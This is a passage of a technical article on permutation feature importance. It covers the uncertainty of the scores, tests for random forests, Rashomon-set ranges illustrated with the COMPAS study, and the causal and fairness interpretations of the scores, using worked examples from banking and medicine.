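| Drop and refit | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Systemic importance | 7.22 | 2 | 1.62 |
| SAGE | 1.9 | 0.595 | 0.405 |

Systemic importance and SAGE give x₂ credit in the second model because it carries information about x₁. This helps an auditor looking for features associated with race, but it could mislead a hospital that wants to know which blood test it can stop running.

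## How much do scores vary between shuffles, samples and equally good models?

The scores in the last table are exact values for known models and a known population. With real data, an analyst can only estimate the scores, and the estimates would change with another shuffle, a different sample of rows or another round of training. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle and average the results, but this reduces only the variation between shuffles.

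### How many shuffles are enough?

In the four-row example, the expected score is 10, but a single shuffle can give anything from 0 to 20, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Averaging the scores from K independent shuffles divides that standard deviation by √K, so ten shuffles reduce it to 2.0.

A single shuffle gives a more reliable score when the dataset has more rows. Suppose the outcome is y = x + e, where x and e are independent standard normal variables, and the model is f = x. The exact score is 2. The table shows the typical error of an estimate from 1,000 held-out rows.

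| Shuffles | Error from shuffling | Error from the choice of rows | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.110 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Every pair of rows | 0 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Shuffling more than ten times gains little, because most of the remaining error comes from having only 1,000 rows. An analyst who shuffled 100 times and reported only the shuffling error would understate the uncertainty by a factor of 12. Scikit-learn's worked example lists a feature if its mean score is more than two standard deviations above zero, but it computes the standard deviation across shuffles of the same rows. That rule can't show whether the feature would still help on new rows.

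Fisher and colleagues average over every pair of different rows, which removes the shuffling error completely. Statisticians call such averages U-statistics and have studied them since the 1940s. They are approximately normal in large samples, and known formulas for their variance give a standard error that reflects which rows were sampled, provided the model was fixed beforehand.

### One fixed permutation instead of many

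In December 2025, Dorador proposed replacing the random shuffles with a single fixed permutation, so that the score is the same on every run. The method sorts the feature's values and shifts each one by half the length of the list, wrapping around at the end. For example, rows with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 receive 2, 3, 0 and 1.

Dorador tested this in 192 simulated scenarios, with 100 to 10,000 rows and 10 or 100 features, and repeated each scenario 50 times. The models were linear and logistic regressions, which have a known true importance for each feature. When the simulated relationship was linear, the average correlations with the true importances were:

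| Task | Fixed permutation | One random shuffle | Ten random shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| Predicting a class | 0.962 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

For predicting a number, the fixed permutation took about 25 milliseconds, compared with 98 for ten random shuffles.

This is weak evidence for the permutation itself, because the two methods also used different measures. Dorador's scores measure how far the predictions move, while the random-shuffle scores measure the rise in loss, which also depends on the model's errors. Going from one random shuffle to ten removes 90 percent of the shuffling variance but raised the correlation only from 0.900 to 0.910, so removing the remaining 10 percent could hardly explain a further rise to 0.953.

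The fixed permutation is repeatable but not necessarily accurate. In the four-row example it gives 16 every time, although the average over all shuffles is 10. Moving every value halfway through the ranks makes the new column negatively correlated with the old one, when it should be unrelated. For a linear model, this multiplies the score by 1.5 if the feature is uniformly distributed and by about 1.3 if it is normal. If a yes/no feature is split evenly, every value is flipped and its score doubles, while a flag with a prevalence of 1 percent is hardly affected. In each of Dorador's scenarios, all the features had the same type of distribution, so the factor cancelled when the program scaled the scores to add up to 1, but it could change the ranking in a table that mixes incomes and flags.

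### Tests for random forests

In 2019, Ishwaran and Lu proposed estimating the standard error of a feature's score in a forest by resampling the data. *Variable selection in social-environmental data* suggests using these standard errors to build confidence intervals and concluding that a feature improves prediction if its interval excludes zero. The intervals widen as the number of features grows, to limit false positives from testing many features. With 20 features, each interval has a confidence level of 99.75 percent instead of 95.

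Breiman had earlier proposed testing the same null hypothesis by dividing a score by its standard error across the trees. Growing more trees shrinks this standard error without adding data, so even a trivial positive score eventually becomes significant. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015) warn against this test in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*.

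Other tests estimate the scores that chance alone would produce. Altmann and colleagues (2010) repeatedly shuffle the outcome column, train a new forest and record every feature's score. A feature's p-value is the share of these chance scores that exceed its original score. The null hypothesis is that the outcome is unrelated to all the features. A feature can pass this test only because it is correlated with an influential one, and Janitza and colleagues explicitly count such features as relevant.

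Hapfelmeier and Ulm (2013) instead shuffle one feature at a time before retraining. Their null hypothesis is that this feature is unrelated to both the outcome and the other features. They trained 400 forests for each feature. At that rate, 20 features would require 8,000 forests, and 5,000 genes would require two million.

Janitza and colleagues found a way to estimate the chance scores with much less computation. In genetic data most features are useless, and the scores of useless features should scatter symmetrically around zero. The negative scores therefore show how large the positive scores could be by chance. The program copies each negative score with its sign reversed and pools the copies with the negative and zero scores. A feature's p-value is the share of this pool above its score, and the null hypothesis is that the feature is useless.

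With 5,000 genes, of which 2,000 have negative scores, the pool contains at least 4,000 values. With the bank's small table, it might contain two values or none, so the method suits only data with many useless features. Ordinary out-of-bag scores also don't meet its assumptions, so Janitza and colleagues split the rows into several parts and score each part with a forest trained on the others. In their simulations, the test controlled false positives, detected informative features at least about as well as Altmann's, and ran much faster. They still describe all these procedures as heuristics, because it is unclear what population quantity a forest's score estimates.

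### AICO: real values against a fixed baseline

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) presents a test of feature importance that works for any model and needs no shuffling or retraining. For each held-out row, the test computes the loss with the feature's real value and with a fixed baseline, such as the feature's average in the training data. It then counts the rows where the real value gives a lower loss. The null hypothesis is that the median improvement is zero or less, meaning the real value helps in at most half of all cases.

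If a feature improves the prediction in exactly half of the rows, the number of improved rows behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. In 100 tosses, the probability of 59 or more heads is 0.044, so 59 improved rows out of 100 are significant at the 5 percent level. The probability of 58 or more is 0.067. To make the false positive rate exactly 5 percent, the test randomly rejects the null hypothesis about a quarter of the time when the count is 58. Giesecke and colleagues suggest that analysts can instead report the interval from 0.044 to 0.067 for that count. The same reasoning gives confidence intervals for the median improvement without assuming that the improvements are normally distributed.

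On simulated data with 12 informative features and 7 useless ones, the test found every informative feature in all ten repetitions and produced no false positives in 70 chances. A test that refits the model without the feature produced 2 false positives, and two tests that redraw the feature conditionally produced 4 and 11. The experiment used neural networks, with a million rows for training and 500,000 for testing, so it doesn't show how well the first test would detect weak effects in a small table.

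Replacing a feature with a fixed baseline removes its real value without adding a wrong one from another row. In a well-fitted linear model, the average improvement from using the real value is therefore β²Var(x), half the permutation score. But the test uses the median improvement, so it can miss a feature that matters greatly for a minority of rows.

The result can also depend on the choice of baseline. The bank's flag for an earlier default equals 1 for 6 percent of applicants. If the baseline is the most common value, 0, nothing changes for the other 94 percent of applicants, so the flag can never be significant. If the baseline is the opposite of each real value, the real value gives the better prediction for about 94 percent of applicants, and the flag is highly significant. Giesecke and colleagues list both baselines as sensible for yes/no features and used the opposite value in their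 simulation.

### Intervals that allow for retraining

A test on one trained model can't show how much its scores would change after retraining. The R package xplainfi, which Burk and colleagues released in March 2026, can also estimate the importance of a feature to a learning algorithm. It trains a new model on each of several random splits of the data and computes a confidence interval from the resulting scores. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm's average score for the feature is zero.

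The splits reuse the same rows, so their scores are not independent. An ordinary interval ignores this and keeps getting narrower as the analyst adds more splits of the same data. The package offers a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which replaces the factor 1/K in the variance of an average over K splits with

1/K + (number of test rows) / (number of training rows).

With 15 splits that each use two thirds of the rows for training, the corrected interval is 2.9 times as wide.

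Burk and colleagues recommend about 15 splits, and the package displays a warning if there are fewer than ten. They include uncorrected intervals only for comparison and say these are not valid for inference. Even the corrected intervals sometimes contain the true value less often than they should. The corrected intervals assume normally distributed scores, and researchers have evaluated them mainly for permutation importance. Most of the package's adjustments for testing many features change only the p-values and leave the intervals too narrow.

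For conditional importance, the package compares each row's loss before and after a knockoff replaces the feature. The null hypothesis is that the replacement does not raise the expected loss. For refitting importance, it tests whether the typical change in a row's loss is zero when the model is retrained without the feature.

Their example with the outcome 2x₁ + x₃ shows how much the null hypothesis matters. Its 5,000 rows also contain x₂, which is correlated with x₁ but doesn't affect the outcome, and x₄, which is unrelated to everything. For boosted trees, permuting x₂ lowered R² by only 0.001, but the p-value was 0.004. The algorithm probably uses x₂ a little as a stand-in for x₁, so rejecting the null hypothesis may well be correct. The conditional test, applied to a forest, gave x₂ a p-value of 0.11.

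The refitting test gave the useless x₄ a p-value of 2 × 10⁻³³. Removing x₄ raised the forest's loss by 0.004, compared with 0.75 for x₁. A useless column can improve a forest, as Mentch and Zhou found. x₄ probably helped here because the number of features considered at each split is, by default, the square root of the total, rounded down, so removing x₄ reduced it from two to one.

### Should one average the models or their scores?

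Retraining can change how the features rank by importance even if the rows stay the same, because many different models predict about equally well. For example, if a bank's data has columns for both monthly and yearly income, one trained model might use only the monthly column and another only the yearly one.

An analyst could average the two models' scores, or average their predictions and score the combined model. Averaging the scores gives each column half of income's full permutation score, but the combined model gives each column only a quarter because it splits the coefficient equally between them.

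In February 2026, Paillard and colleagues argued that it is better to combine the models before computing importance. Their main argument concerns refitting importance, which is the loss of a model trained without the feature minus the loss of a model trained with it. Each model's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the same features, and the difference between the two excess losses distorts the score. Suppose a feature's true importance is 0.10. If a typical model has an excess loss of 0.20 with the feature and 0.14 without it, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.14 − 0.20 = 0.04. Averaging the scores from ten such pairs of models still gives about 0.04.

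Averaging the models' predictions reduces the excess loss itself, because their individual errors partly cancel. For squared loss, Paillard and colleagues show that combining B models multiplies the error in the score by roughly

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

where ρ is the correlation between the models' predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the error in the example shrinks from 0.06 to 0.033 and the estimate rises to 0.067. With a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 0.91 and there is little benefit. The formula leaves out systematic errors that all the models share, which averaging can't remove.

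Combining the models gave more accurate refitting scores on three standard test functions, with both forests and neural networks. Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten boosted-tree models explained 54 percent of the variance on average, and their combination explained 62 percent. Scoring the combination gave clearer evidence for two proteins that earlier research had linked to insulin and body fat. Averaging the separate models' scores instead gave error bars that largely overlapped zero for these proteins.

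The advantage also holds for SAGE, but Paillard and colleagues found that it was "barely visible" for permutation importance. The same model makes the predictions before and after shuffling, so most of its excess loss cancels in the difference between the two losses. Analysts who use permutation scores should therefore not expect the same gain, even if the combined model predicts much better.

### Model class reliance: the range over all good models

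Fisher and colleagues ask how high and how low a feature's score can be among all models that predict well, instead of averaging scores. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear models, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model, ideally the best in the class. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance (the ratio form of the permutation score) in this set.

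In the earlier example with y = x + e, let the class contain every model of the form f = bx. A model's loss is 1 + (1 − b)², and its loss after scrambling x is 2 + b². The best model has b = 1, a loss of 1 and a reliance of 3. With a tolerance of 10 percent, b can range from 0.68 to 1.32 and the reliance from 2.2 to 3.4, so every good model in this class depends heavily on x.

For the bank's monthly income, the range would start at 1, because a good model can use yearly income instead. It would have no upper limit unless the class restricted the size of the coefficients, since large coefficients on the two columns can cancel. Scrambling both columns together avoids this problem. If the lowest reliance is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, and the analyst can drop a feature with little loss of accuracy when its highest reliance is close to 1.

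Finding the range means searching the whole class for the models with the highest and lowest scores. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and for kernel regression, a flexible relative of linear models, but leave the problem open for neural networks.

### The COMPAS study

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. The researchers used the records of 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian. They trained models to predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendant reoffended.

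They scrambled race and sex as one group, then age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as another. They trained on 500 defendants, computed the scores on the other 2,873, and counted a model as good if its loss was within about 10 percent of the reference model's. The 95 percent intervals account for variation due to the choice of defendants.

| Features scrambled | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
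|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models don't use race or sex at all. In others, scrambling these features raises the loss by as much as 56 percent. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score, and possibly none, and that the other three features matter more.

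This conclusion about a secret formula assumes that the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on substitutes missing from the records, such as a defendant's neighbourhood. The data can't confirm that assumption. The ratio is also awkward here because COMPAS reproduces its own scores without error, so its loss is zero. It seems safer to apply the ranges only to models that approximate COMPAS using the five recorded features.

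A model could still rely on race indirectly even if the range for race and sex were low. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions can partly stand in for race where arrest rates differ between groups, yet their analysis treats prior offences as acceptable features.

They also used simulations to check how well the ranges work when the model class is wrong, fitting linear models to increasingly curved relationships and trying to estimate the true relationship's reliance on each feature. Intervals from model class reliance were two to four times as wide as ordinary intervals from retraining a single model, but they remained dependable up to moderate curvature, where the ordinary intervals began to fail. With stronger curvature both methods failed, and adding rows generally made the errors worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

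### From a range to a distribution

The ends of a range come from the most extreme models, so the range doesn't show whether most good models agree. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly, Katta, Rudin and Browne instead resample the rows many times, find the good models for each new sample and compute a feature's importance in each model. The resulting distribution shows, for example, what share of the good models give the feature a score below 0.05. It covers variation between both samples and models.

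The method requires finding all the good models, which Paillard and colleagues say has been possible only for simple model classes. They present their own approach as an alternative for more complex models, but their experiments compared a combined model with the average score of its members, not with a distribution over every good model. The two approaches also suit different purposes. A biologist looking for relevant proteins may want the single most accurate estimate, whereas an auditor asking whether a lender could predict equally well without using sex needs to see how far the good models disagree.

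## What may one conclude from a high or a low score?

Suppose the bank shuffles its earlier-default flag many times on held-out applicants and finds that the average loss rises from 0.10 to 0.13, with an interval for the rise that excludes zero. The bank can then safely conclude that, for similar applicants and under this loss and this kind of shuffling, its model predicts worse without the flag's true values. People usually want to conclude more than that, but each stronger claim needs its own assumptions, which often fail in real data.

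### Barometers and drugs

Suppose a model predicts rain from whether a household barometer reads low. The reading is low on 30 percent of days, and rain follows 70 percent of those days and 10 percent of the others. If the model predicts exactly these probabilities, its mean squared error is 0.126, and shuffling the feature raises it to 0.277. The model relies heavily on the barometer, but moving the needle down would not cause rain. Molnar and colleagues give the similar example of wet ground, which helps predict tomorrow's weather only because it carries information about today's.

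Under certain conditions the score does measure causal effects, and Fisher and colleagues state them in their Proposition 19. Let T be a binary treatment, such as a drug, and let C be the patient's other features, recorded before treatment. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the drug and Y₀ without it, although only one of them ever happens. The conditional average treatment effect, CATE(c), is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ among patients whose other features equal c. The proposition concerns squared loss and one particular predictor, f₀, which gives the true average outcome for every combination of T and C. Its model reliance on the treatment is

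MR(f₀) = 1 + (Var(T) / U) × (S₁ + S₀).

Here U is the average variance in the outcome that remains once T and C are known. S₁ is the squared average effect among treated patients plus the variance of CATE(C) among them, and S₀ is the same sum for untreated patients.

The formula follows from how shuffling changes the predictions of f₀. Shuffling changes a patient's prediction only when it gives that patient the wrong treatment status, and the prediction then moves by the patient's CATE. Since f₀ makes no systematic errors, the expected squared error rises by the square of that change. The average of a square equals the squared average plus the variance, which gives S₁ and S₀.

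The causal reading needs two assumptions besides having the right f₀. Conditional ignorability means that, among patients with the same C, whether a patient takes the drug is unrelated to that patient's potential outcomes. A randomized trial guarantees this, but hospital records usually don't, because doctors give drugs to the patients who seem to need them. Positivity means that for every value of C some patients take the drug and some don't.

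The barometer model fails ignorability because the table omits air pressure, which differs between days with a low reading and other days. Adding the true air pressure would fix this, provided that the barometer is sometimes wrong. The average outcome would then no longer depend on the barometer reading, and the reading's score under f₀ would be zero. Analysts can rarely be sure that they have found every such variable. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives the same warning about its own importance scores.

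Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, extend the result to treatments with several categories and to continuous doses. For a dose, the score is the average squared difference in expected outcome between a patient's own dose and a dose drawn at random from the other patients. They add that extrapolation biases estimates of the score when features are highly correlated.

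A low score doesn't rule out a cause either. As a treatment becomes nearly universal, Var(T) approaches zero and the reliance approaches 1, which means no reliance, even if the drug saves many lives. The score can also drop to that level if the data include the variable through which the treatment works, such as blood pressure measured after a drug has lowered it.

### Direction and size

Even when every assumption holds, one can learn little about a feature's effect from its score. In Khan and colleagues' simulated data, the feature x₅ lowers the outcome by 2 per unit in every row. The feature x₁ raises the outcome by 2 per unit in half the rows, chosen by coin toss, and lowers it by 2 per unit in the rest, so its average effect is zero. Both features have a true permutation score of 8.00.

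The squares in the formula stop opposite effects from cancelling. Fisher and colleagues point out that a treatment with an average effect of zero can therefore still matter for prediction if it helps some groups more than others. This helps find treatments that deserve a closer look. But a doctor reading a bar chart of scores couldn't tell x₁ from x₅, and would need to plot the predictions for each group separately.

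The score doesn't show how large a feature's effect is for any one person. Suppose half of a hospital's patients take a drug that shortens every stay by one day. Under f₀ and squared loss, the drug scores 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. A drug that shortens the stay of one patient in 100 by ten days, and has no effect on the others, also scores 0.5 if the other features identify those patients.

### Why the scores don't add up to a total

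Many charts rescale importance scores to add up to 100 percent, so readers may say that income "accounts for 40 percent" of a model's accuracy. This reading is wrong when features interact, because the same interaction can count in full toward each feature's score, as it does with the two fair coins. Suppose a vault opens only when two keys are both turned, and each key is turned half the time, independently of the other. A perfect model predicts whether the vault is open. Shuffling one key's column makes 25 percent of the predictions wrong, so the two scores add up to 50 percentage points. Shuffling both columns together, as a pair, makes only 37.5 percent wrong, and always guessing "shut" makes 25 percent wrong.

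When correlated features share credit, the sum of their scores can instead fall below the score of the group. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, argue that common importance scores are easy to misread because they mix a feature's standalone contribution with interactions and dependencies. They split each score into these three parts and prove that their decomposition is unique. An analyst comparing two features with equal scores could then see that one predicts well by itself and the other only in combination with other features.

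SAGE scores are designed to add up to a total. Ewald and colleagues note that SAGE divides the value of an interaction evenly among the features involved without reporting how large the interaction is. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues against requiring a fixed total. In a linear model with two correlated features, that requirement would make the first feature's score depend heavily on the second one's coefficient, even though a unit change in the first feature always moves the prediction by the same amount. It seems better to leave scores in units of loss and to shuffle features together to measure their combined importance.

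### When a high score signals a leak

Suppose the bank's table includes a column for calls from its collections department, which phones customers after a missed payment. If 10 percent of applicants default, and exactly those applicants receive calls, a model can predict perfectly from that column alone. Shuffling the column makes 18 percent of the predictions wrong, and every other feature scores zero. These scores are accurate for the model and the table, but new applicants have never had a call, so the model would predict that all of them will repay.

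This problem is called leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the features. Testing on held-out rows doesn't reveal it, since they contain the same column. Ranking features by importance is an easy way to find leaks, because the leaking column often scores far above the rest. For each high-scoring feature, the analyst should check when someone recorded its value and whether that value will exist when the model makes its prediction. Partial leaks are harder to spot. If the department calls only a third of defaulters, the column may look like an ordinary good predictor.

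### What a low score can hide

A feature can score low because a near-copy provides almost the same information, as with the monthly and yearly incomes. It can also carry information that doesn't help reduce the loss. Suppose freelancers and salaried employees earn the same on average, but freelancers' incomes vary far more. A model trained under squared error to predict income learns averages, so employment status doesn't improve its predictions and scores zero. A lender worried about very low incomes would still want to know an applicant's employment status. Ewald and colleagues construct a similar case, in which one feature controls only the spread of the outcome and the best possible model under squared error ignores it.

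Sometimes a score is low because the model failed to learn the relationship. If the outcome is x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting straight line is flat. x therefore scores zero in a linear model, although it completely determines the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that one can't draw reliable scientific conclusions from a model that generalizes badly, because it doesn't represent the data.

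Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has failed in this way. If the outcome is mostly chance, even f₀ will explain only a small share of the variance, and its scores will still be correct. The failure depends on how far the model falls short of the best possible one. Nobody knows that gap for real data, but if a different kind of model predicts much better on the same held-out rows, the first model's scores are weak evidence about the world.

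A low score also doesn't mean that the feature never matters, since shuffling a rare flag, such as one for a severe allergy, changes few rows. An analyst who cares about patients with that allergy should measure the rise in loss among them alone.

### A zero score for sex or race

A low score for sex is weak evidence that a lender's model doesn't discriminate, because deleting the column guarantees a score of zero. Suppose a bank removes sex from its data, then refuses every applicant who works part time and accepts the rest. If 40 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men who apply work part time, the bank refuses women four times as often, even though sex has an importance score of zero.

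Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness correspond to different senses in which a sensitive attribute could be irrelevant:

- Demographic parity requires predictions to be unrelated to the attribute, which the part-time rule violates.
- Equalized odds requires them to be unrelated among people with the same true outcome, for example among applicants who would repay.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a person's sex, with all the consequences of that change, wouldn't alter the prediction.

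Shuffling the column for sex tests none of these fairness criteria, because it leaves the part-time column unchanged. Earlier impossibility results, which Raskutti and colleagues cite, show that a model can't in general satisfy several fairness criteria at once, so an auditor has to choose one before measuring.

Their framework also covers proxies, features that stand in for the attribute. It treats the attribute as the outcome and tests whether a feature carries information about it that the other features lack. This test can miss proxies that overlap. If the table contains both a part-time flag and weekly working hours, neither may add much information about sex to the other, so both could pass. Predicting sex from all the model's features together avoids the problem. Comparing the model's decisions for men and women is more direct, but the bank must then record sex for the audit even if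 the model never uses it.

### Which association does a nonzero score prove?

Scientists often want to conclude that a feature is associated with the outcome, either on its own or given the other features. Ewald and colleagues worked out when each kind of score supports this conclusion. Their results concern exact scores in the whole population, not estimates, and many require an optimal model, meaning the best possible predictor for a given loss. One of the losses is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

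| Method | A nonzero score proves association with the outcome | Conditions | Extra conditions for a zero score to prove no such association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | on its own | the feature is unrelated to the others among rows with the same outcome | model optimal for cross-entropy; feature also unrelated to the others overall |
| Conditional redraw | given all other features | exact redraw; any model | model optimal for cross-entropy |
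| Drop and refit | given all other features | both models optimal for squared error or cross-entropy | both optimal for cross-entropy |
| Model trained on the feature alone | on its own | optimal for squared error or cross-entropy | optimal for cross-entropy |
| SAGE, conditional version | given at least one set of other features, possibly empty | optimal for squared error or cross-entropy | optimal for cross-entropy |

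The last column uses cross-entropy throughout because its optimal model predicts the whole distribution of outcomes. The optimal model under squared error predicts only the average, so it can miss features like the freelancers' employment status.

Conditional redrawing is the only method in the table whose nonzero scores can be interpreted without assuming that the model is optimal or that the features are related in a particular way. If a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, a value redrawn to fit the rest of its row is statistically indistinguishable from the real one, even given the outcome. The loss is then the same before and after the redraw for any model, so a nonzero score proves that the feature adds information. In practice the redraw is never exact, so this conclusion depends on how accurately the features are modeled, rather than on the predictor.

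Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute the entry for shuffling. They prove that, for the best possible predictor, the permutation score is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing given the others. They assume that the outcome equals its true average plus noise unrelated to the features (with a similar condition for yes/no outcomes), and that no feature is an exact function of the rest. They argue that the best predictor doesn't use features that add nothing, so shuffling them can't change its predictions. On this account, shuffling detects association given the other features, even though the new values are drawn without regard to those features.

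A simulation by Ewald and colleagues helps show how the two sides differ. The outcome depended on x₄, x₅ and their product. Feature x₄ was generated from x₃, while x₁ and x₂ were nearly identical to each other and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions, trained on 7,000 rows, explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the held-out rows. Shuffling gave importance to x₄ and x₅ but missed x₃, which is associated with the outcome but adds no information about it once x₄ is known. This result fits Reyero Lobo and colleagues' account.

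Shuffling also gave importance to x₁ and x₂, although neither is related to the outcome. This is consistent with Ewald and colleagues' results, because the two features are near-copies of each other and so fail the table's condition for shuffling. The trained model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is almost zero on real rows. By the linear-model formula, that term alone gives each feature a score of about 0.26, or 25 times the model's original loss of 0.0103. The best possible predictor has no such term, so this result does not contradict the theorem about that predictor, but it shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail for a trained model, even an extremely accurate one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that models stop depending on useless features as the training data grow, and they report experiments with many kinds of model that support this assumption. Until an analyst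 has checked that the assumption holds for the model at hand, a nonzero permutation score proves only that the feature is related to the outcome, the other features or a combination of them.

The conditions matter for refitting too. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest with default settings on 731 rows of bicycle rental data. From its refitting scores, they concluded that temperature, season and several other features are associated with daily rentals even given the remaining features. That conclusion is plausible, but it requires both the original and the refitted forest to be optimal, and they concede that it is virtually impossible to be certain of this in practice.

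### What to report beside a score

A score of 0.03 means little without its context. For the bank's flag, a useful report might read:

> On 2,000 held-out applicants, the model's mean squared error was 0.100, compared with 0.140 for predicting the average default rate for everyone. Shuffling the earlier-default flag, which 6 percent of applicants have, raised the error by 0.030 (30 shuffles; 95 percent interval 0.022 to 0.038, accounting for which applicants were sampled).

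The comparison with 0.140 shows that the model has learned something. The prevalence is a reason not to compare the flag directly with income. The report should also name any features strongly correlated with the flag and give the score for shuffling them together. If the analyst used noise instead of shuffling, the report should state the size of the noise in the same sentence as the score.

Burk and colleagues distinguish between scores that describe one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the true relationship in the population. The report above describes one fitted model. A claim about the algorithm requires scores from several retrained models, and a claim about the population also requires an argument that the model is close to the best possible predictor.

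Testing many features requires a correction. With 5,000 useless genes and a 5 percent threshold, about 250 will look significant by chance. Burk and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features selected, in exploratory work. For confirmatory work they prefer the stricter standard of limiting the chance of even one false positive. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that reporting the "top ten features" controls neither error rate.

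Reyero Lobo and colleagues also know of no fully valid test for whether a permutation score is zero. Ordinary t-tests give too many false positives, particularly when features are highly correlated. They list tests with proven error rates for conditional redrawing and for refitting. An analyst who wants to claim that a feature adds information should therefore base the p-value on one of those tests and use the permutation score to describe the model.
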